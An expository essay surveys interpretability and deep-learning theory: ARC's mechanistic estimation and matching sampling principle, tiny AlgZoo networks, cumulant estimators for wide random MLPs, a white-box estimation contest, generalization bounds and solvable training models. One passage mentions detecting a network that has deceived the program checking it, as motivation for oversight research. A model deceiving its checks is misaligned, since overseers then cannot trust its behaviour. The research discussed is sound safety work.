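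None of this shows that studying trained networks is pointless. People can still examine what a network discovers when it learns to play Go without human help. Sutton also wrote that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. This separate claim is close to Lillicrap and Kording's, and the success of large-scale learning doesn't establish it. The history of engineering is somewhat encouraging. Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics, which went on to explain much more than engines. If Sutton's lesson applies to the study of networks at all, it may favour finding explanations with general methods that use a lot of computation over working them out by hand.

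## Explanations written for machines rather than people

An explanation that a computer finds doesn't have to be readable by people. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, argues that trained networks generally contain structure too complex for people to understand fully. It proposes writing explanations in a formal language for an algorithm to use. Such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable.

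Lillicrap and Kording's incompressibility argument only concerns compact explanations, so it doesn't rule out explanations written for machines. Without a human reader, an explanation is instead judged by whether an algorithm can use it to work out how the network behaves at least as accurately as it could by running the network, for the same amount of computation. The researchers mainly want to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic, which may be far too rare to show up in any test.

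### Estimates deduced from structure

A mechanistic estimate of a network's behaviour is deduced from the network's structure. The usual alternative is sampling, or running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling relies on the assumption that untested inputs are like the tested ones.

Suppose a program checks a network's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the network and the checker shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

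10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one such case. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately with about a million runs, or three million in total. That many runs would find each condition only about once, so a precise estimate would take perhaps a hundred times as many. The result also depends heavily on having the structure right. If a single kind of input triggered all three conditions, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

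Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have no exact definition of "mechanistic", but one of them, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), gives the rule that an estimator must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour it has seen. Suppose someone wants to know what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors, and finds that 520 of the 1,000 numbers they check do. A sampler would estimate 52 percent. A mechanistic estimator might start by assuming that the share is 50 percent and that one number reveals nothing about another. It would then use the 1,000 results to correct the estimate only for those numbers, raising the overall share by about two millionths of a percentage point.

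This estimate could be badly wrong if the starting assumption is wrong. The researchers conjecture that there would then be a structural reason for the error, which an explanation could include. Unlike the worst-case proofs of Gross and colleagues, a mechanistic estimate doesn't have to be certain and may treat unexplained parts as typical.

### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. Consider a network M with weights θ that takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. The task is to estimate its average output over x for a given c. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every set of weights has an explanation π that is at most about as long as the weights. For every tolerance ε > 0, the estimator meets three conditions:

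- It takes no longer than a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].
- It is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe the performance of sampling with 1/ε² runs. Suppose a network is right 95.3 percent of the time, and the output is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. The variance is 0.953 × 0.047 ≈ 0.045. With ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs and has a typical error of √(0.045/10,000) ≈ 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimator has to be as accurate in about the same time.

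The context c is included so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer. Because the explanation can't depend on c, it has to help with many questions about the network.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates why the principle might be true with a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, when a simple analysis suggests 50 percent. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. Suppose only the first ten bits affect the output. Given this fact as an explanation, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits. If it can check only 512, it can count the rest as half ones and half zeros. When the outputs follow no pattern, its squared error is typically about a quarter of the error from 512 random samples. Because the advantage can be this small, the principle is only that the estimator can match sampling. The researchers expect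 to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

So far the evidence comes mostly from random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes estimators that compete with sampling on tasks such as estimating the share of possible assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. None of these problems has learned parameters. The researchers also conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this conjecture is true in several cases but false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The original principle, which requires only that a mechanistic estimator match sampling, is still open.

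### Finding an explanation

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. In a second version of the principle, an explaining algorithm tracks the network's training and builds up the explanation as it goes, using about as much computation as the training itself.

One reason to watch training as well as inspect the finished weights is that someone could scramble the weights. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, no analysis of them would help explain the network, but a record of its training still might.

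It is less clear what the explanation would contain. The researchers' best guess is that it would be a kind of compression, describing a random process that would typically produce weights like these. For AlphaZero, it might combine the short training program with longer programs that produce the same network faster. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a "huge red flag".

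### A network with ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) introduces a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The center's researchers have worked most on the networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. The smallest of these has two neurons and ten weights, and it reads only two numbers, so the right answer is the position of the smaller one.

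Analysing the trained network allowed the researchers to build a version by hand that is always right. After the first number, x₁, the two neurons have the activations

a = max(0, x₁) and b = max(0, −x₁).

After the second number, x₂, they change to

a′ = max(0, −a + b + x₂) and b′ = max(0, a − b − x₂).

The network scores the first position as a′ − b′ and the second as b′ − a′, then picks the position with the higher score. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the first step gives a = 2 and b = 0. The second step gives a′ = max(0, −2 + 0 + 1) = 0 and b′ = max(0, 2 − 0 − 1) = 1. The scores are −1 and 1, so the network correctly picks the second position.

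This always works because a − b equals x₁ whatever the sign of x₁. The neurons therefore hold the positive parts of x₂ − x₁ and x₁ − x₂. The scores are x₂ − x₁ and x₁ − x₂, so the smaller number gets the higher score.

After a rescaling that doesn't affect its answers, the trained network has weights with the same signs but less convenient sizes. Its second score minus its first is

D = p x₁ − q x₂,

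where p and q are positive and depend on which neurons are active. In the hand-built version both are always 2. In the trained one, they take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of the wedges, knowing which of p and q is larger is enough to prove that the network is always right.

The other two wedges contain the line x₁ = x₂, where the correct answer changes. The network's answer changes on the line p x₁ = q x₂ instead. Here p and q agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, so the angle between the two lines is about half of 1/2,048 radians. The network is wrong only in the gap between them. There is one such gap in each wedge, so together they span about 1/2,048 radians of a full circle of 2π. The inputs come from a normal distribution that favours no direction, which makes the error rate

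(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the error rate that the researchers measured. The calculation took only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

### Surprise accounting

Comparing an estimate with sampling shows how useful it is, but the Alignment Research Center uses another measure, surprise accounting, to judge whether an explanation is complete. It counts the bits of surprise in the facts that the explanation relies on, then adds any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. A check that could equally well have gone either way adds one bit. Finding that two numbers agree to one part in 2¹¹ adds 11 bits. For the ten-parameter network, the count is:

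| Fact about the trained weights | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Which of p and q is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| The near-equality of p and q in the other two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The calculation gives the error rate nearly exactly, so almost no surprise remains. By comparison, someone who expected the network to guess at random and found it right on 1,000 inputs in a row would have 1,000 bits of surprise to account for.

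The researchers say they fully understand a network when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights. They reason that training can make a network unusual only to the extent that it selects for something, so a complete explanation shouldn't need more coincidences than that selection can account for. They consider 40 bits plausible here, because training probably had to make p and q nearly equal in both wedges. But they didn't measure the optimisation independently, so their claim of full understanding is partly a judgement, though a reasonable one for a network this simple.

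### From ten parameters to 432

The same analysis would not work for much larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Checking them one by one would soon produce more bits of surprise than there are bits in the weights, and would be slower than sampling.

The next network has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 percent accuracy. The researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks, and their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they more or less understand this network, but are less sure than with the smaller one. They also built a version by hand that is 99.99 percent accurate.

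A network with 432 parameters finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. The researchers looked for features in it and worked out approximately what five of its 16 neurons do. One stores the largest number before the latest one, or zero if none of those numbers is positive. Another stores how much the latest number raises that maximum. After the inputs 3 and 5, for example, the first holds 3 and the second holds 2. Each of the other three calculates the maximum of either all the numbers so far or all but an earlier one, and subtracts the latest number from it. A maximum that leaves out one number is useful because it differs from the overall maximum only if the missing number was the largest, and then it equals the second-largest.

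This idea was enough to build a network by hand that calculates all ten such maxima and reaches 99 percent accuracy. But the hand-built network has 22 neurons, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to them. Most of the remaining 11 have many strong connections, and the approximations are less accurate for the more complex neurons. Many people would find this partial account enlightening, but it doesn't predict the 95.3 percent figure.

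The Alignment Research Center has challenged others to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Since a single estimate could be right by luck, the method must work on average over many versions of the network with noise added to their weights. Readers have described the roles of more neurons, but nobody appears to have met the challenge. A few months after this challenge, the center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

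### Wide random networks

Mechanistic estimates have been more successful for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights and layers of equal width. Their algorithm uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network.

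The algorithm passes statistics through the network in place of inputs. These statistics, called cumulants, describe how activations are distributed. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution.

Suppose a neuron in the first layer has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two independent inputs, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Its weighted sum z then has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If z is normally distributed, the neuron's average activation, which is the average of max(0, z), is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. Averages are harder to calculate in the next layer, because the activations it receives are no longer normally distributed and vary together, since they depend on the same inputs. But in a wide network each neuron adds up many activations, so its weighted sum is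 still close to normal, and a few higher-order cumulants can correct most of the difference.

If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width. With K = 3, doubling the width divides the squared error by about eight. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², faster by a factor of n. The proof applies to networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and only when ε² is at most about 1/n².

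The researchers ran experiments with the more common function max(0, z) and networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same number of operations, the algorithm's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The algorithm often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers hadn't optimised their code for the hardware.

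The results for rare events matter more for the goal of predicting catastrophes. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output neuron's input exceeds a high threshold. Sampling with N samples is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1/N. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, but its error was still below 30 percent for probabilities of about one in 570,000, which is 100 times lower than 1/5,695.

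The method also allows training without sampled inputs, by using gradient descent to lower the estimated loss. An event that never occurs in the training data could then still affect the weights. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 this way to imitate a random network of width 16. The training worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

Trained networks are harder to estimate because training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm leaves these out. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to part of the first step in a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the remaining task is to update the estimate after each training step. The researchers expect this to be much harder.

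### A contest between estimates and sampling

Even for random networks, sampling is hard to beat when the network is deep. In 2026 the center and the competition platform AIcrowd held a contest to estimate the average activations of random networks within a fixed budget of computation. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons each. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling.

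The organisers used networks 16 layers deep and 1,024 neurons wide in the second phase to make methods based on cumulants more competitive. Wu and colleagues had conjectured that their algorithm's squared error depends on depth L and width n through (L/n)ᴷ. The ratio L/n fell from 1/8 in the first phase to 1/64 in the second, which for K = 3 would make the squared error about 500 times smaller if the conjecture holds. *Everything we tried*, by the second-phase contestant 504aldo, reports that a method based on cumulants scored about 200 times better than sampling.

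The contest also produced accurate estimates that nobody can explain. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of published methods, describes a simple estimate that tracks only averages and covariances. Multiplying its result by 0.992 reduces the squared error to about a third. jamesrahenry writes in *predicting a network without running* that two teams independently found nearly the same number, and that nobody can derive it.

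In the second phase, 504aldo found that the covariances, multiplied by a single number for each layer, could replace part of the fourth-order cumulants. This halved the error without adding computation, but why it works is an open question. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction. The Alignment Research Center had encouraged contestants to use language models, but was unsure whether it could draw general insights from entries written mainly by these models.

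The definition of "mechanistic" is also hard to apply to an estimate that uses a factor such as 0.992. The estimate comes from the weights, but contestants chose the factor because it worked on other networks whose average outputs they already knew from sampling. They assumed that new networks resemble old ones, which is the kind of inference mechanistic estimates are meant to avoid.

### Whether this is understanding

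The main objection to this programme is that an account no person can grasp is computation, not understanding. Someone who gives an unreadable file to an algorithm and gets back a probability has learned the probability but can't say what the network does or why. Beisbart's scientist, who answers every what-if question by running the network again, is in a similar position.

The Alignment Research Center largely accepts this objection. In the dispute between ambitious and pragmatic researchers, it describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". It says it cares more about applications such as estimating rare events than about understanding for its own sake. The objection is therefore correct by the standards of human understanding set out earlier, but it doesn't apply to the researchers' aim, which is a form of prediction. The principle sets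 a clear standard for that aim.

An estimator that uses a network's structure is still different from a table of the network's past outputs. The table covers only the inputs it lists, whereas the estimator could identify a danger that no test has ever triggered. People also want understanding for this purpose, but with an estimator the algorithm draws the conclusion and a person has to decide whether to believe it.

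The experiments suggest that people can gain insight into a network without getting a good estimate, or the reverse. In the 432-parameter network, they learned what several neurons do but couldn't use this to make an accurate estimate. With the factor of 0.992, they got a better estimate without learning why. In the ten-parameter network they had both, because the facts that gave the error rate also showed the researchers how to build a perfect version.

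People can also understand an estimator without understanding the networks it analyses. Wu and colleagues can explain why sums over many neurons are nearly normally distributed and which errors shrink with width. Their design depended on this understanding, since the error no longer fell with width when they removed two adjustments that their theory had suggested. But their method reveals little about any particular random network beyond the numbers it calculates, and a random network has no learned computation to explain.

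Understanding the estimator matters because its most valuable results would be the hardest to check. Researchers can check an estimate of one in 570,000 by drawing a very large number of samples, but they can't draw enough to check an estimate of one in 10¹⁸. The principle also doesn't require the estimator to verify that its explanation is true. The Alignment Research Center argues that this is acceptable if the method provably works on average over the randomness of training. Without such a proof for trained networks, users would have to trust both an algorithm and an explanation that they can't read.

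One proposed use of machine-readable explanations, which would make them more like ordinary ones, is to detect when a network's output looks good for an unusual reason. An algorithm that knew why the network usually behaves well might notice, for instance, that the network had deceived the program that checks it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that nobody has yet stated this idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly put it aside while it works on estimating loss.

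## General theorems, solvable models and a mechanics of training

An explanation of one network may be useless to a person or an algorithm dealing with the next network that engineers train. A theorem can cover a class of networks, including ones nobody has trained yet. But the most general theorems guarantee very little about deep networks, and theorists who want precise answers have had to study much simpler networks.

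### Guarantees for every classifier at once

The main question in statistical learning theory, the classical mathematics of learning from examples, is when a classifier that does well on its training data will also do well on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of judging whether a mango is good by its colour and softness. A classifier here is a boundary between good and bad mangoes on a chart of colour against softness. If someone draws a boundary beforehand and tests it on 10,000 mangoes, its error on them will be close to its true error, the probability that it misjudges a new mango. But training picks whichever boundary did best on those mangoes, and with enough boundaries to choose from, some will do well by luck.

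The standard solution is uniform convergence, which covers all the classifiers in a class H together. Let S be a training set of m examples drawn at random from the same source as future cases. For a classifier h, let L_S(h) be its error on the training set and L(h) its true error. The uniform convergence bound is the smallest ε for which

Pr [ |L(h) − L_S(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H ] ≥ 1 − δ.

In words, with probability at least 1 − δ, no classifier in the class looks more than ε better or worse on the training data than it really is. It then doesn't matter how training chooses among them. For a class of k classifiers, a standard calculation shows that ε is at most

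√(ln(2k/δ) / 2m).

With 1,000 boundaries, 10,000 mangoes and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.3 percentage points.

Most classes contain infinitely many classifiers, so theorists replace k with a measure of capacity. For yes-or-no labels, a class's capacity is the largest number of examples that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight boundaries can label some sets of three mangoes in every way, but no set of four. The central theorem of the field is that uniform convergence holds for every source of data exactly when the capacity is finite. Capacity can differ from the number of parameters, as with the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter, α, but infinite capacity.

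This theory is very attractive because it is general. It applies equally to mangoes, photographs and medical records, and, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, it doesn't assume that the world is simple. However, a small gap between training error and true error doesn't help if every classifier in the class is bad, and enlarging the class to include better ones weakens the guarantee that the gap is small.

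### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether this theory could explain the success of deep networks. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, and gave every image a random label. They then trained ordinary image classifiers on it without changing the learning rate or other settings. The results for a small relative of InceptionV1 with 1.65 million weights were:

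| Training labels | Random cropping and weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | No | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | No | 100% | 9.78% |

The network memorised all the random labels, and this took only a few times longer than learning the true ones. It did no better than chance on the test images. A larger Inception network learned 95 percent of about a million random ImageNet labels, and the CIFAR-10 networks also memorised labels for images of pure noise.

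A uniform convergence bound has to hold for every source of data, including one that produces random labels, where the gap between training and test accuracy is about 90 percentage points. The bound for this network and this amount of data must therefore be at least that large, even when the labels are true and the actual gap is only 11 to 14 points.

Extra measures against overfitting don't explain the good results either, since random cropping and weight decay together raised test accuracy by only about three points. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples with d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in their network.

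### Counting only the networks that training finds

One response is that a network able to memorise random labels doesn't have to memorise when it is trained on real photographs. Theorists could therefore limit their bounds to networks that training can produce from real data. Many later bounds do this by replacing the number of weights with quantities such as how far training moves the weights from their starting values.

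In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested these bounds by training five-layer networks on different numbers of handwritten digits, using one example per training step. Ten times as much data reduced the test error to about 37 percent of its previous value but made the bounds nearly five times larger, because the weights moved further. This is a problem for the bounds, even though they behaved better with larger batches, because a good explanation of generalisation should not predict that more data makes it worse.

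They then proved that in some cases uniform convergence gives no useful bound, whatever class is chosen. In their simplest example, each input has a few useful coordinates, which determine whether its label is +1 or −1, and a huge number that contain only noise. A linear classifier gives each input a score and predicts the label from its sign. After training, the useful coordinates contribute 4 points towards the right label.

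On a training example, the noise coordinates contribute about 32 more points towards the right label, because the classifier has stored that example's noise. On a new input, their contribution is random, typically about 1 point in either direction if there are 1,024 times as many noise coordinates as training examples. A training example therefore scores about 36 and a new input about 4, give or take 1, so the classifier misclassifies only about one new input in 30,000.

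Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set, and nothing else, changes the scores to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Noise is equally likely in either direction, so the reversed set is as likely to occur as the original. Uniform convergence requires each classifier's error on nearly all possible training sets to be close to its true error, and the few exceptions must be the same for every classifier. Those exceptions cannot include every classifier's reversed set. The bound is therefore close to 100 percent, even if the class contains only classifiers that are almost always right.

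Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden neurons, which they trained to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of the moved points, even with 60,000 training points, but almost no randomly drawn points. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny distortions around the training data. The proofs cover only particular models and don't apply to training with explicit measures against overfitting, such as weight decay.

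### Bounds that are not vacuous

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can still work indirectly. They apply it to a surrogate, a related classifier that fits the training data less closely, and then bound how much worse the trained classifier can be. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, removing the noise part leaves a surrogate with very few parameters. This is a good reply for a linear classifier, in which the noise part is easy to identify, but nobody has an equally simple way to find it in a large network.

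Other researchers have looked for bounds that are better than guessing. Many use PAC-Bayes, in which they assign a probability to every possible network before seeing the training data. The less probable the trained network was, the weaker the guarantee. If shorter descriptions get higher probabilities, the result resembles the description-length bound given earlier. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) credits Dziugaite and Roy with the first bound better than guessing, which they obtained in 2017 for a small handwritten-digit classifier whose weights vary randomly. It also notes that most later bounds hold only for randomised or compressed networks. A bound for Llama 2, for example, covers a version with weights rounded to two bits rather than the model people use.

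Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained much tighter bounds by describing only the changes that fine-tuning makes to a language model. They trained models with billions of parameters on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They then transferred the new skill to a version in which fine-tuning could adjust very few numbers. If that change takes C bits to store and there are m training prompts, the guaranteed accuracy on new prompts is roughly

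training accuracy − √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m),

as long as the researchers sample many answers per prompt. With 200 bits, 10,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the subtracted term is about 9 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning produced changes that took 14,796 times as many bits on average, which would raise the term to about 1,000 points. The compressed models kept 84 to 97 percent of the ordinary ones' performance, and the guarantees were within 6 to 11 percent of their measured accuracy.

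Someone who only wants to know a model's accuracy doesn't need this bound, because testing the model on 10,000 new prompts would give a guarantee within about 1.2 points without any compression. The bound is more interesting as a way to explain the model's success on new prompts by how little the model had to change. It doesn't explain why the original model was already so capable.

Bounds for a whole language model are much weaker. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound on GPT-2's loss of 14.84 bits per token. The measured loss was 7.37 bits, and guessing tokens uniformly at random gives 15.62. When the bound was calculated from less data, it rose to 20.11 bits, which is worse than random guessing.

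### Simplicity without a theorem

Networks can generalise even when they fit their training data perfectly, and a popular explanation is that training tends to find simple solutions. Gradient descent provably does this in some linear models, where it finds the smallest weights that fit the data. For deep networks, researchers have proposed that training tends to find smooth functions, or functions with low Kolmogorov complexity.

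Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training may be biased towards simple functions but argue that this doesn't yet explain why networks generalise. Classical theory defines simplicity for a class of classifiers, and a theorem connects it to small gaps between training and test error. The theorem applies even to a small class made up entirely of complicated classifiers. The newer explanations instead rely on the simplicity of a single network, for which Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem. How simple a function looks also depends on the language used to describe it. PAC-Bayes bounds come closest to a theorem about single networks, but they are tight only if networks that fit the data have short descriptions, which depends on the data.

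The explanation therefore needs a further premise, such as that the world is simple or that people collect and organise data in ways that produce simple patterns. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the first premise too sweeping to explain much. The random-label experiment supports their general point. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the labels, the network went from generalising well to not generalising at all, so any explanation of that difference must take the data into account.

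### A network with two weights

To build a solvable model, theorists choose data and a network simple enough that they can calculate the whole course of training. They give up generality, but they can see exactly which assumption produces which behaviour.

Consider a network with one input x, one hidden neuron and no nonlinear function. It multiplies x by a weight w₁ and the result by a weight w₂, so its output is w₁w₂x. The right output is sx, where s is the strength of the pattern in the data. If x² averages 1, the loss is ½(s − w₁w₂)². Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights change at the rates

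dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂) and dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂).

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. What matters for the output is the product u = w₁w₂, and by the product rule

du/dt = w₂ × dw₁/dt + w₁ × dw₂/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − u).

If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal. Both squares are then equal to u, so that

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

When u is tiny, the factor 2u makes learning very slow. As u grows, learning speeds up, and it slows down again as u approaches s. The result is an S-shaped curve:

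u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)),

where u₀ is the starting value. The network reaches half of its target at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s. Starting from u₀ = 0.001, this is 1.33 for a pattern of strength 3 and 3.45 for a pattern of strength 1. The share of each pattern that the network has learned is:

| Time | Strength 3 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
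| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

The delay comes from having two layers. With a single weight w, the rate would be dw/dt = s − w, and the network would reach half of its target at about t = 0.69 regardless of the strength s. With two weights, the gradient of each is proportional to the other weight, so neither can grow quickly until both have grown a little.

Simon and colleagues describe how Saxe and colleagues extended this result in 2014 to deep linear networks, which have many neurons per layer but no nonlinear functions. These networks learn many patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the patterns, the network learns each pattern independently along an S-curve, and learns the strongest first.

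### What carries over to real networks

Nonlinear networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complicated ones, and smaller starting weights often strengthen this tendency, as the model predicts. This order could help networks generalise if the strong patterns in a dataset are real and the weak ones are mostly noise. In the table, stopping training at t = 2 would leave the network with nearly all of the strong pattern and hardly any of the weak one. But the model does not guarantee that noise is weak, so this explanation of generalisation is a hypothesis about natural data.

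The equations also imply that w₁² and w₂² change at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant throughout training. Theorists first noticed such conserved quantities in linear networks and later traced them to a symmetry, which here is that doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged. Neurons that compute max(0, z) have the same symmetry between their incoming and outgoing weights, so they have a conserved quantity too. Ordinary training, which uses larger steps and random batches, changes these quantities slowly and predictably.

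But a deep linear network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has, so it can't do the things that make deep networks useful, such as recognising dogs from pixels. Theorists have solved some models that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights, but each covers only a particular effect. Simon and colleagues list a general solvable model of this kind as an open problem.

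### Frozen features

Theorists can also keep the nonlinear functions and simplify the network by making it infinitely wide. Under the usual scaling, each hidden neuron changes less in training as the network gets wider, because more neurons contribute to the output. The one-input network used earlier to explain maximal update parameterisation is an example. With this scaling, 10,000 hidden neurons and a learning rate low enough to prevent divergence, a training step that changes its output by 1 changes each input weight by only about a millionth of its size. At infinite width, the hidden neurons keep the features they had at random initialisation.

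The network f then depends on its weights θ in a very simple way:

f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ are the starting weights. This is a straight line in the weights, although it can be a complicated function of x. The effect of a training example x′ on the output for another input x depends on a single quantity, the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

Because K stays the same throughout training, the mathematics is that of linear regression. Theorists can therefore calculate how training will proceed and what the average test error will be. They can also see how a network's architecture affects which functions it learns easily.

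The theory is exact, but it leaves out feature learning, which many researchers most want to explain. An infinitely wide InceptionV1 of this kind could only learn how to combine its initial random features, so it would never develop curve or wheel detectors. As a result, the theory often overestimates how much data real networks need. It also doesn't reproduce the S-curve. If the factor 2u in the two-weight network stayed at its starting value, the network would learn strong and weak patterns at the same relative speed.

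Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that shows how easily training can switch between the two kinds, often called "rich" and "lazy". The researchers trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to match the output of one with three. In the rich case, they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, so its weights had to grow a lot, and they gathered around the directions of the three neurons. In the lazy case, they multiplied the output by 30, and the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

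Another infinite-width limit, in which the network's initial output is much smaller, keeps feature learning but is harder to solve. Huang and Deng (2026) write in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that theorists have shifted their attention from lazy training, in which features stay fixed, to networks whose features change. The theory of lazy training may still describe some practical cases, since there is evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to lazy. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, uses a related kernel without assuming infinite width. Ren treats the influence of one training example on another as a force that depends on their similarity and the size of the current error, and uses this to explain why networks take a zigzag path when they learn difficult examples.

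### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that such results are the beginnings of a single theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They cite five kinds of evidence: solvable models, simplifying limits, simple empirical laws such as scaling laws, theories of hyperparameters such as maximal update parameterisation, and similarities between networks with different designs.

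One of the empirical laws concerns curvature. In the earlier example with the loss 50x² + 0.5y², the highest stable learning rate is 0.02, which is 2 divided by the curvature in the x direction, 100. When researchers train real networks on the full dataset at every step, the largest curvature rises until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there. It stops rising because the weights start to overshoot, and the oscillations push them towards regions where the loss curves less. Theorists have not yet explained why the curvature rises in the first place in realistic networks.

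Simon and colleagues want the mature theory to have seven properties:

- Fundamental: it follows from the basic description of training, without unexplained assumptions.
- Mathematical: it makes unambiguous quantitative statements.
- Predictive: simple, repeatable experiments confirm its claims.
- Comprehensive: it covers training, internal representations and final weights in a single picture.
- Intuitive: it is simple and gives insight.
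- Useful: it helps engineers, for example by reducing the need to tune hyperparameters, and supports work on AI safety.
- Humble: it is explicit about where it stops working.

No current result has all seven properties. Scaling laws are predictive and useful, but nobody has derived them from a description of training. The two-weight network is fundamental and intuitive, but it covers very little.

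Comprehensiveness and intuitiveness are probably the hardest properties to combine. A theory that covers more of a network usually needs more variables, and the frozen-feature limit shows how much a simplification can remove. Simon and colleagues compare a theory of everything to a map as large as the world, and they would sacrifice detail for insight. They expect learning mechanics to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, so it may not apply to the networks that people understand best, such as the ten-parameter network that finds the smaller of two numbers.

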